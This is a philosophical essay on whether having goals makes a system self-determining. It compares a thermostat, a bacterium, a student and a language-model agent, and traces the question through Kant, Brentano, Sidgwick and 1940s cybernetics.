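# Does having goals make a system self-determining? Intentionality, purpose and autonomy in organisms, persons and machines

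## What is being asked: aboutness, goals and self-determination

A goal, in the broadest use of the word, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. Self-determination is the capacity to set, endorse or revise one's own goals. Having goals may not require self-determination, though it is easy to assume it does because adult humans usually have both. A heating controller works towards an outcome, biologists describe single cells as searching for food, and companies sell software agents that take an instruction and pursue it over many steps. Philosophers of mind, ethicists, theoretical biologists and artificial intelligence researchers all ask whether any of these systems governs itself and, if it doesn't, whether it has goals in any serious sense.

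Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy", "purpose" and "intentional" each have more than one established meaning, so people can switch meanings mid-argument without anyone noticing.

### Aboutness and goal-directedness

The term that causes the most confusion is "intentionality". In philosophy it means aboutness. A state has intentionality if it is about something, as a belief can be about the weather. This covers more than doing something on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Intentionality*, an intention is one specific state of mind with a special role in producing action, but beliefs, hopes and fears are also about things. Someone who dreads a thunderstorm is in a state with intentionality, even if they don't intend to do anything.

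Only some states with aboutness are goal-like. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list. A customer uses the list to decide what to put in the bag, so if the bag and the list disagree, the customer has made the mistake. A detective who records the customer's purchases may write the same words, but if they disagree with the bag, the detective's list is wrong. Beliefs work like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world, while desires and intentions work like the customer's because the world is supposed to come to match them. Representing a goal means having a state that works like the customer's list.

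Goal-directedness is behaviour that tends towards an outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it, whoever or whatever set the outcome. This definition does not require a representation. Goal-directedness is part of teleology, the explanation of a thing or act by what it is for. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) counts his readers as goal-directed systems, and arguably his house plants and thermostats too, but he does not take every goal-directed system to be a purposeful agent. He also answers the old objection that teleology makes the future cause the present. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation cannot depend on a later event causing an earlier one.

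Teleology does not bring aboutness with it. A heart is for pumping blood, and it isn't about blood or anything else.

### Four cases

A household thermostat has a set-point, the value that a feedback device works to reach. In the older mechanical kind, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room cools, closing the heater's circuit, and bends back as the room warms. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, so the thermostat is goal-directed by the definition just given. The set-point corresponds to the customer's list, and the strip to the detective's. It is harder to say whether either is *about* the temperature. The strip carries information, since its bend varies lawfully with the warmth of the room, as the mercury in a thermometer does. But a belief can be false, and it is difficult to explain falsehood by lawful correlation alone. The other questions are easy here, because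 the householder chooses the set-point and the device has no means of choosing another.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by short tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes how the cell uses this movement to search. Receptors detect a sugar or an amino acid, and a chain of proteins carries the signal to the motors that drive the cell's flagella, its rotating propellers. Runs lengthen if conditions improve as the cell swims and shorten if they worsen. The cell needs a memory to make this comparison, and slower chemical changes to the receptors provide one by lagging behind the current concentration. The state of the receptors therefore depends on the recent past as well as the present, unlike the state of a thermostat's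 strip. It is hard to say whether the receptors' state represents sugar, and another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, illustrates the difficulty. It appears to follow gradients of ethanol because they lead to food sources such as plant roots or decaying matter, and not for the food value of ethanol itself. If its internal state is about something, the chemistry alone does not settle whether it is about the ethanol or the root.

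No designer gave the bacterium its goal. Swimming towards food helps keep the cell going, and some theorists hold that self-maintenance is exactly what makes a goal a system's own. Self-maintenance is a system's continual production or repair of the parts and conditions its existence depends on. Whether a bacterium can revise its goal is a separate question. Colin and colleagues report that *E. coli* puts more resources into swimming when food is poor and fewer when it is rich, but the cell looks to be following one inherited policy in different circumstances. Bacteria that acquired the ability to digest pollutants apparently also evolved an attraction to them, but that change occurred in the lineage over generations, not in any single cell.

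A student choosing a career thinks about hospitals and law firms, and acts on those thoughts. She can also ask whether she wants the career she has been working towards, and give it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of self-government usually require competence, such as the ability to reason and control herself, and authenticity, meaning that the motives she acts on are in some sense her own and not simply imposed from outside. A daughter who enters the family firm because her parents never let her consider anything else may be competent but lack authenticity. This is called heteronomy, in which something other than a person's own will fixes her goals or principles.

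The fourth case is a language-model agent instructed to repair a faulty program. Such an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It reads the code, runs the tests, edits a function and runs the tests again. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for such systems, defines an agent partly as a system that makes multi-step plans "to achieve user-specified goals" and can act without human approval of each step. As it works, the agent produces text that names files and errors. Philosophers disagree over whether this text has original intentionality, the aboutness a state has in its own right, or derived intentionality, which words on a page get from the people who use them.

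Whether this agent can revise its goal depends largely on the kind of goal. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else, and a final goal for its own sake. This agent can give up on patching one function and rewrite another instead, which changes an instrumental goal but not the goal of making the repair. It is much less clear whether it could set aside the repair for reasons of its own, or whether it has a final goal at all and not just an instruction.

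| Case | Is some state about something? | Is behaviour directed at an outcome? | Is the goal the system's own? | Can the system revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed; the strip at least carries information | Yes | No, the householder picks it | No |
| Bacterium | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if self-maintenance is the standard | The lineage can, the cell apparently not |
| Student choosing a career | Yes | Yes | Usually; upbringing and pressure can cast doubt on it | Yes, on most accounts |
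| Language-model agent | Disputed; perhaps only derived | Yes | Not if the user's instruction is its source | Means, yes; final goal, disputed |

The column on ownership is the least stable, because a system's own goal is one that belongs to it *by some stated standard*, not merely because a maker, user or observer assigned it, and these standards differ a good deal. *E. coli* meets a standard of self-maintenance but would fail one of reflective endorsement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) disregards where a goal came from and considers only whether anyone retains authority over its pursuit. By this standard, an agent whose owner can revoke its instructions is a delegate, while an agent whose maker wrote its goals but kept no authority over them is autonomous. This is a sensible way to work out who is in charge, but it has little to do with self-determination. Taken alone, the condition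 would also fit a thermostat permanently sealed into a wall, even though sealing it in would not give it any control over its set-point.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers generally use "autonomy" for different properties. As Totschnig (2020) observes in *Fully Autonomous AI*, researchers in AI and robotics generally mean the capacity to operate independently of human guidance, and they assume a fixed goal. This is operational autonomy, the carrying out of a given task without continuous human guidance. Philosophers generally mean a stronger property, self-determination, which is deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle will be. Kant described this as giving oneself the law.

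Operating without supervision is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-determination. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of arithmetic without supervision. Its autonomy can be high by their measure, yet it does not set, endorse or revise any goal, and running for longer would not bring it closer to doing so. Conversely, a person with severe paralysis may depend on others for every movement and still decide what to do with her life.

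Most scales of machine autonomy use the engineer's meaning, even at their highest levels. The top level of one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, is a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, but the scale doesn't specify where the tasks come from. At Feng and colleagues' highest level, the user only observes, but they define the user as whoever issued the initial request, so the goal still comes from outside the system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility, combines the two meanings by using self-directedness to cover both freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals, although a system could have much of the first without the second.

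Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, draws nearly the same line. Weak autonomy is choosing the means to goals that come from outside, while strong autonomy includes setting one's own goals and values. He also places the two at opposite ends of a continuous spectrum, which the calculator agent gives some reason to doubt. So does his own design, which reaches strong autonomy only by adding a separate function that lets the system rebuild its standards of evaluation, and increasing weak autonomy does not produce that function.

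### Determinism

"Determination" has another meaning in the debate about free will, and the two are easy to confuse. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces the conflict to two worries, which can be applied to the student and her career. One is that she could not have chosen otherwise if the past and the laws leave only one possible future. The other is that she is not the ultimate source of her choice if causes from before her birth guaranteed it. Some compatibilists reply that she could have chosen otherwise even if determinism is true, and others that free will doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

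An incompatibilist who thinks that self-determination requires free will would therefore want to know whether determinism is true before writing "yes" in the student's row. But determinism, if true, applies to the thermostat as much as to the student, so it could show that neither is self-determining but couldn't explain why one is and the other isn't. To explain that difference, we have to look at how each system gets its goals and what it can do about them.

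### What "implies" means

If goals imply self-determination, then nothing could have goals and lack self-determination. This claim is much stronger than saying that the two usually occur together, or that one is evidence of the other. A single clear case of goals without self-determination would refute it, and the thermostat looks like such a case.

A defender of the implication can answer the thermostat example only by denying that the thermostat has real goals. This is legitimate, but the defender needs an independent reason for the higher standard. If "real goal" simply means "goal of a self-determining system", the implication is true by definition and uninformative.

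Someone might restrict the claim to systems that represent their goals. That may exclude the thermostat, but it still includes small children. A two-year-old reaching for a biscuit has a desire about the biscuit if anyone has desires about anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives young children as its example of people who lack autonomy. It seems desperate to deny that the child has a goal, and more plausible to say that she already has a little self-determination, since toddlers refuse things and change their minds. So the result depends partly on how much revising or endorsing of goals self-determination requires, and a low enough requirement might include some machines as well as the toddler.

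One of three competing answers is the separability view, which holds that a system can have goals without governing them, so having goals does not make it self-determining. The philosopher Alfred Mele holds a view of this sort about human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Agency*, he thinks that a theory of intentional action need not also be a theory of autonomous or free action.

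On the strict view, only self-determining systems have real goals, and "the thermostat's goal" is shorthand for the householder's goal. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a biological version in 2009, tying even minimal agency to metabolic self-maintenance. Bacteria then qualify as agents without mentally representing a goal, while artificial systems do not qualify.

On the explanatory view, whether a system has goals depends on which explanations of it work best, and there is no deeper fact about real goals that accounts for their success. In Daniel Dennett's version, it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so supports successful predictions of its behaviour. Whether the repair agent is self-determining would likewise depend on whether treating it as the author of its goals explains anything that treating it as the executor of someone else's goals leaves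 out.

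## Kant and Brentano, 1785 to 1874: acting on ideas is not yet ruling oneself

Aristotle thought that something could act for an end without thinking about it. His examples in the *Physics* are swallows building nests, spiders spinning webs, and plants sending roots down for nourishment and growing leaves to shade their fruit. His opponent held that teeth might come up sharp in front and broad behind by necessity, just as rain does not fall for the sake of the corn, and that animals whose parts happened to fit together survived. Aristotle replied that coincidences are rare while teeth nearly always come up this way, and that whatever isn't coincidence must be for an end. This argument is weak because something can be regular without being for anything. Winter rain, which he thinks is too frequent to be chance, looks like an example. He is more persuasive against people who deny there is a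 purpose unless they see someone deliberating. "Art does not deliberate", he writes, and if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, calls this remark puzzling, since some craftsmen obviously need to deliberate. It makes more sense if "art" means the know-how that fixes what a ship has to be like, because know-how doesn't deliberate even when the shipwright does. Ends of this kind require no representation or choice.

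### Acting on representations

Immanuel Kant made representation part of what it is to want something. His *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) defines the faculty of desire as a being's power to bring things into existence by means of its ideas of them. Other translators write "representations" for "ideas", and Kant's word covers perceptions and images as well as thoughts. His *Critique of Judgement* (1790) gives the example of a house that is rented out. The house brings in the rent, but the thought of the rent led the owner to build the house.

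Animals can also act on their representations. Kant, in the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), equates life with this capacity, and uses the term *arbitrium brutum*, brute choice, for choice that only sensory impulse can determine. A dog that smells meat and goes after it would be an example. On Kant's view, impulses affect human choice but don't determine it. The dog has a goal, and even a state that works like the customer's shopping list in Anscombe's example, but it doesn't govern itself.

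In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagines a creature that has reason but leaves everything to instinct. If nature had wanted only our happiness, he argues, it would have done better to let instinct choose both our ends and our means, because instinct would have secured that happiness more reliably. Reason would have served only to let the creature admire this arrangement. Such a creature would be very good at pursuing goals but would not have set any of them itself.

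Kant calls it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that a person's actions are free because their causes, her own ideas and desires, are inside her. Some of his contemporaries thought that this was all freedom amounted to. They compared it to the motion of a clock, which we call free because the clock moves its hands itself and nobody has to push them. On their view, a creature moved by its own ideas would be freer than a stone that somebody throws.

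Kant argues that if earlier events made a theft necessary, the thief was not free when he acted, because the past was no longer in his power. This holds even if the causes were his own ideas, since those ideas were caused by his earlier states, which had still earlier causes. The German philosopher Leibniz had used the phrase "spiritual automaton" for a being driven by ideas rather than by moving matter. If our freedom were only of this kind, Kant writes, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a kitchen device that turns a roast by itself once wound up.

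Self-awareness would not change this. Kant imagines a human being as an automaton built and wound up by God, much as the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. It could think and be conscious of its own spontaneity, but it would be deluded if it took that for freedom, since the ultimate cause of its movements would lie "in a foreign hand".

Of the two complaints about the turnspit, Kant's argument relies mainly on the one about determinism, which applies equally to a person. A compatibilist will deny that determinism would remove a person's freedom. Kant accepts that it would, so he has to put freedom outside time. He says that a person's conduct, considered as part of nature, could be as predictable as an eclipse, and yet the same person, considered as a thing in itself, is free. The complaint about the foreign hand doesn't require such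 a large assumption, because it doesn't depend on determinism. Nothing in the turnspit decides that the roast should turn, however many of the causes are inside it, and the same could be true of a more elaborate device that represented the roast.

### Giving oneself a law

The *Groundwork* defines autonomy as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself", a definition philosophers later applied to artificial intelligence. Kant reaches it by arguing that a free will can act without alien causes determining it. But he thinks every cause works according to some law, so a free will can't be lawless. Since nothing else gives it a law, it must give itself one.

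Kant also thinks he can say which law this is. It can't mention any particular object, such as wealth or comfort, because then the rule would come from that object and the person's liking for it. That leaves only the form of a law, so a free will acts only on maxims (personal principles of action) that could also hold as laws for everyone. This is Kant's principle of morality, and he concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

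Heteronomy results when the will takes its law from an object instead. I then ought to do one thing because I want another, so the rule is conditional. In Kant's example, the conditional rule is that I ought not to lie if I want to keep my good name, while the moral rule is that I ought not to lie even if I would suffer no disgrace. Theories that base morality on God's commands are heteronomous by this standard, and so are theories that base it on the agent's own happiness. In the latter case, Kant says, nature gives the law through the person's inclinations.

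This is far from the ordinary idea of self-government, in which doing what one most wants is usually a good sign. Kant doesn't object to wanting to be happy, but he thinks happiness should be set aside when duty is in question. The commentary *About the Groundwork* points out that he applies the words "autonomous" and "heteronomous" to wills and principles, and that later writers extended them to actions. So it would be a mistake to read him as condemning the student who chooses medicine because she likes hospitals.

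The step from self-given law to morality is the hardest to accept. Suppose a man thinks carefully about his life and decides to devote it to collecting stamps. Kant has to say that the man's law comes from the stamps, through his fondness for them. The collector could answer that he has many inclinations and that his own decision gave this one its authority. If that is a good answer, a person can govern himself by a principle that has nothing to do with morality, and self-determination requires less than Kantian autonomy.

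Kant allows for this lesser capacity. He writes that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in that it "sets itself an end". According to a translator's note to the *Groundwork*, his later work on religion distinguishes three predispositions in human beings. Animality covers the instincts for survival, procreation and company. Humanity is the rational capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole. Personality is the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and to be accountable for following them. We can at least imagine a planner with humanity and no personality, which would choose and revise its ends without recognising any law that applied whatever its ends were. It would do much more than the dog, and most people would call it self-determining.

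### The watch and the tree

Kant also describes a kind of purpose that doesn't involve a will. In the *Critique of Judgement*, he imagines someone finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand in an apparently uninhabited country. They would attribute it to a rational being rather than to the wind or the sea. The hexagon is a product of art, and its purpose comes from whoever drew it. Kant asks how something could be both a purpose and a product of nature. His provisional answer, in section 64, is that it would have to be both cause and effect of itself.

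Kant's example is a tree, which produces other trees of the same species. It also produces itself as an individual by growing. For Kant, this is more than adding material, because the tree first converts the material into a form that nothing outside it could supply. The tree's parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, which in turn sustain it, and stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. If the tree loses a part that neighbouring parts need, other parts may compensate.

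Section 65 turns this into a definition with two conditions. The parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets the first condition, since nobody would make its wheels except to go in a watch. But one wheel doesn't produce another, and a watch doesn't make new watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. The cause of its parts is outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole. Kant says that a watch has only moving power, while an organism has "formative power" and is an organised and self-organising being. Modern theories that base a system's own goals on self-maintenance start from this passage.

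Kant considers grass a natural purpose because of how it is organised inside, not because it is good for cattle. Sandy soil left behind by the sea is good for pine forests, but he denies that usefulness of this kind is enough to show that nature put the sand or the grass there for that reason. His distinction between internal organisation and usefulness to something else is close to the one between a system's own goal and a goal that somebody assigns to it, and he draws it without mentioning choice.

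A tree can therefore be a natural purpose and lack autonomy of the will, because it has no will. Autonomy belongs to beings that act on principles, and a tree has none. On Kant's account, it doesn't even have desires, as the dog does, unless it acts on representations, and nothing in the description of growth and repair requires that it does. An animal has both the organisation and the desires but still gives itself no law. The word "self" in "self-organising" means only that an organism's parts are caused by its other parts and not by a maker, so it doesn't support the idea that an organism rules itself.

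Kant calls the concept of a natural purpose regulative and not constitutive, which means that it guides our investigation of organisms without telling us what they are in themselves. People who dissect plants and animals have to assume that nothing in the body is there in vain, because otherwise they would have no guiding thread. They are using a distant analogy with their own purposeful action. Kant thinks we should also look for mechanical explanations as far as we can. Explaining everything mechanically and judging some things by their purposes are compatible as advice to investigators. They would contradict each other as claims about how the world works, but he thinks reason can prove neither claim. In sections 75 to 77 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant also denies that we can infer an intelligent creator from our need for the idea of purpose in studying organisms.

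Kant therefore gives only limited support to anyone who holds that organisms have real goals and machines don't. He draws a principled distinction between a tree and a watch, but he doesn't claim to know that the tree has purposes independently of how we have to judge it. He seems closer to the explanatory view, but its defenders think a successful explanation settles the question, whereas Kant leaves open whether mechanism and purpose have a common ground that we can't know.

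### Sidgwick's objection

If a free will is a will under moral laws, then a thief's will doesn't seem to have been free when he stole, and it is hard to see how we can blame him. Kant's followers ran into this problem within a few years. On the usual reading, Carl Christian Erhard Schmid suggested in 1790 that when someone acts wrongly, something beyond all experience must have stopped their reason from taking effect. Karl Leonhard Reinhold thought this left nobody responsible for doing wrong, and in 1792 he defined free will as the power to choose either for or against the moral law.

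The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick put the objection most clearly in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), where he argues that Kant uses the word "freedom" for two things. We have "Good" or "Rational" freedom to the extent that reason guides us. Sidgwick admits that this sense fits the way people talk, since we call someone a slave to appetite but never a slave to reason. We show "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom as much when we choose wrong as when we choose right. Neither is the power to act without any motive, a power Kant rejects.

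Sidgwick finds both senses of freedom in Kant's texts. In the discussion of the theft, Kant wants to justify blame, so the thief has to be free in the neutral sense, and the timeless self that appears as a scoundrel must be as free as the one that appears as a saint. Elsewhere Kant wants to show that reason can move us without help from desire, and he describes freedom as causality according to unchangeable laws. Sidgwick points out that a will that is free in this second sense must actually follow the laws it lays down, not merely be able to lay them down.

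He doesn't think Kant could fix the problem by choosing his words more carefully. If Kant keeps only neutral freedom, he has to give up or drastically change what he says about heteronomy. On that view, the saint's actions are as much a part of the natural order as the scoundrel's, and the scoundrel expresses himself in choosing a bad life as fully as the saint does in choosing a good one. Giving in to desire would therefore no longer make us subject to an alien world. If Kant keeps only rational freedom, he loses his account of responsibility.

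The standard reply uses a distinction that Kant drew in 1797 and that the English word "will" tends to hide. *Wille* is the will as a source of principles, and Kant identifies it with practical reason. *Willkür* is the power of choice, which we use when we decide to do something and know that we can bring it about. According to Noller and Walsh's summary of Kant's *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, the *Wille* only gives laws and so is neither free nor unfree, and only the power of choice can be called free. The thief's *Wille* gives him a law against stealing. His *Willkür*, which greed affects but doesn't determine, adopts a different principle. He is responsible because he chose freely, and he is in the wrong because he broke a law that his own *Wille* gave him.

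This would be a good answer if Kant had stuck to it, but in the same work he refuses to define freedom of choice as the ability to choose for or against the law. He says that only the capacity to follow reason's law is really an ability, and that the possibility of departing from it is an inability. He had taken a similar view decades earlier. Kozyra, in *Kant on Will and Freedom*, quotes notes from between 1764 and 1779 in which Kant asks whether a person can do moral evil from free resolve, and answers "No!" Scholars still disagree about how much the distinction achieves. *On a Supposed Solution to the Reinhold/Sidgwick Problem* challenges the idea that the 1797 text contains a solution at all. Morgan sees what is arguably a real dilemma, because it seems Kant cannot both make wrongdoing blameworthy and show that the moral law binds us unconditionally. If the will has no built-in allegiance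 to the law, it is unclear why the law should bind it, and if it does have one, it is unclear how it could choose to do wrong. Morgan thinks Kant saw the problem and had a way out.

Kant's talk of an inability may sound less strange if we compare it with arithmetic. A person who can add may still get a sum wrong, and the mistake counts against her because she had the ability to get it right. Theft is a harder case, because people choose to steal but don't usually choose to make mistakes in arithmetic. So the distinction between *Wille* and *Willkür* lets Kant say that wrongdoers have autonomy, but it doesn't explain why they fail to act on it. Having autonomy may be enough for self-determination. A person who thinks hard about her goals and adopts terrible ones has still set them herself, which couldn't be true if only good choices were self-determined.

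### Brentano on aboutness

Kant's account of desire assumes that a representation is *of* something. Franz Brentano made this the defining feature of the mind. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he revived the medieval term behind the modern philosophical use of "intentionality" and argued that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object. When someone sees or desires, there is something she sees or desires. Brentano also claimed that nothing physical has this feature. By physical phenomena he meant things that appear to us, such as colours, sounds and warmth, so he wasn't directly comparing minds with brains or machines, although later philosophers often treat his thesis as if he were.

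Both parts of the thesis are open to doubt. A vague feeling of gloom doesn't seem to be about anything in particular, and a map is about a place without having a mind. Brentano's defenders can reply that the gloom has an object that is hard to identify, and that the map's intentionality is only derived.

Even if Brentano was entirely right, we could not tell from a state's aboutness who set the goal. He divided mental phenomena into presentations, judgements, and what he called phenomena of love and hate, a class that includes both feeling and willing. He distinguished these classes by how a state relates to its object, not by how the state originated. To judge is to accept or reject something, while to love or hate is to be for or against it. A daughter raised to enter the family firm has a desire that is about the firm, and so does a sister who weighed up several careers and chose it freely.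 A dog's desire for meat is about the meat. If a thermostat turned out to have a state that was really about the temperature of the room, Brentano would have to count that state as mental, but the householder would still have chosen the set-point.

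## Cybernetics, 1943 to 1966: purpose as feedback, and the question of whose purpose it is

If Kant's watch runs slow, it stays slow until somebody adjusts it. Machines that correct themselves are much older than Kant. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on their history, the first on record was a water clock designed by Ktesibios of Alexandria in the third century BC. It kept the water in one of its vessels at a constant level, much as a toilet tank does. In the 1940s this kind of mechanism became the basis of a theory of purpose.

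The theory came out of war work. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

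### The classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow study how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and ignore how the object works inside. They define "behaviour" as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and divide this very large class four times.

They first define behaviour as active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, even if it got that energy elsewhere earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively. So does a soaring bird, because the energy it controls stays outside it.

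"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends it by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to her mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or how far. The paper calls the purpose of such an act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That is hard to reconcile with a method that ignores physiology, and it does more to justify talk of purpose in people than in machines.

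Rosenblueth and colleagues don't think every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel's designers want it to be random. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any particular final condition. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because reaching a target is part of how it works, so they call such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

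The word "intrinsically" separates the torpedo from the gun, but it doesn't mean that the torpedo chose the ship or gains anything by sinking it. An older tradition calls a purpose intrinsic if a thing has it in its own right, and extrinsic if it comes from a maker or user. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the cyberneticists could never make sense of that older distinction. The torpedo supports his argument, because by the older standard its purpose is as extrinsic as a knife's.

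The third division concerns feedback. In negative feedback, signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go past it. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but probably too fast for feedback, since the snake's nerves have no time to correct the movement. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error, a much narrower meaning than usual. It also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the example of the snake. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, but no signal guides it from then on.

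Finally, teleological behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict one path, but someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict both the target's path and the stone's. Shooting with a bow takes prediction of a still higher order. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage. This would make humans better at reaching goals, but it would not in itself give them more control over what the goals are. The anti-aircraft predictor, for example, could have worked perfectly without any control over which aircraft to shoot at.

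### A feedback loop in numbers

The 1943 paper has no equations, but a simple one shows what its authors had in mind. Suppose that a machine is built to face a lamp and is pointing 10 degrees to the left of it. At each step it measures the error and corrects a fraction *k* of it, so that

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

If *k* is 0.5, the error goes from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the machine settles on the lamp. If *k* is 1, it gets there in one step. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but by less each time. At 2 it swings between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right forever. If *k* is 2.2, the error goes from 10 to −12, then 14.4, then −17.3, where a minus sign means the machine is pointing to the right of the lamp. Each of these corrections is in the right direction but so big that it increases the error.

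Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way and compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. According to Nahas, Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such uncontrollable swings, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues also propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with patients is their best evidence that they were doing more than relabelling familiar facts, because they had worked out from machines how a feedback system fails and then found the same failure in people.

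The equation also shows why this kind of teleology is compatible with determinism. The previous error and *k* together determine the next error, and light reaching the machine now steers it towards facing the lamp later. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that people lost faith in teleology mainly because they took it to involve causes that come after their effects. They define teleology as the opposite of non-teleology, not of determinism, so a torpedo and a clock can both be fully deterministic even though only the torpedo is teleological. This does not answer Kant's complaint about the foreign hand, since a machine can correct all its errors and still be working towards somebody else's end.

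### Where the set-point comes from

The equation contains the distance from the set-point but not the set-point. A machine built to point directly away from every lamp would obey the same equation with the same numbers. So feedback can explain how a system reaches its goal but not why it has that goal rather than another. The householder supplies the thermostat's goal.

A second loop could supply the set-point instead. In some heating systems, one loop keeps the water in the radiators at a set-point, and another raises that set-point whenever the room is below 20 degrees. The water's set-point may then change many times a day without anyone touching it. But the second loop has its own set-point, 20 degrees. A third loop could lower that whenever the heating bill goes over a budget, but then somebody has to choose the budget. Two loops could also adjust each other, so that neither ranked above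 the other, but they would do so by a rule that neither had set. A similar regress threatens the idea that a person could choose her own character.

Living bodies also change their set-points. Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the term "homeostasis" for the body's regulation of its internal conditions, saw that demands on a system might alter the value it seeks, as the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch points out in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. During a fever, for example, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual, but nobody thinks that a feverish child has decided to be hot. If self-determination meant only that something inside a system changes one of its set-points, both the feverish body and the heating system would qualify. The set-point that changes in the heating system is more like an instrumental goal, because the water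 gets hotter in order to warm the room.

### Taylor's exchange with the cyberneticists

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained an attack on the 1943 paper by the American philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) points out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a perfectly static object exhibits behaviour when the things around it move. He also notes that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary, loose sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any state that a process ends in would satisfy that. He further argues that it is difficult to pick out the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

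In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Richard Taylor seems to "emphatically object" to all or nearly all of their original paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses an example from their reply as an epigraph. A car is following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

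If we only want to know how the car keeps up with the man, it may make no difference whether a driver or mechanical controls steer it. But suppose the driver recognises the man as his brother and brakes. Mechanical controls would brake only if something in their design led them to. So the two cars could behave identically in this chase and differently in others, depending on what would make each one stop. An observer who watches only outward behaviour can still discover this difference if he watches more than one chase. The example therefore supports Rosenblueth and Wiener on how goals are pursued, but it doesn't show that the driver and the controls have the same relation to the goal.

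Nahas notes that the reply also changes the classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, and that its examples are a compass and a weighted roulette wheel. This is consistent, since a compass needle returns to north when someone disturbs it, but it makes purpose much more common than most people would expect.

In the rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose. He proposed that purposeful behaviour requires an agent who desires something in the future and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the behaviour will help bring it about. He also said that we don't have to watch our own behaviour to find out what our purposes are.

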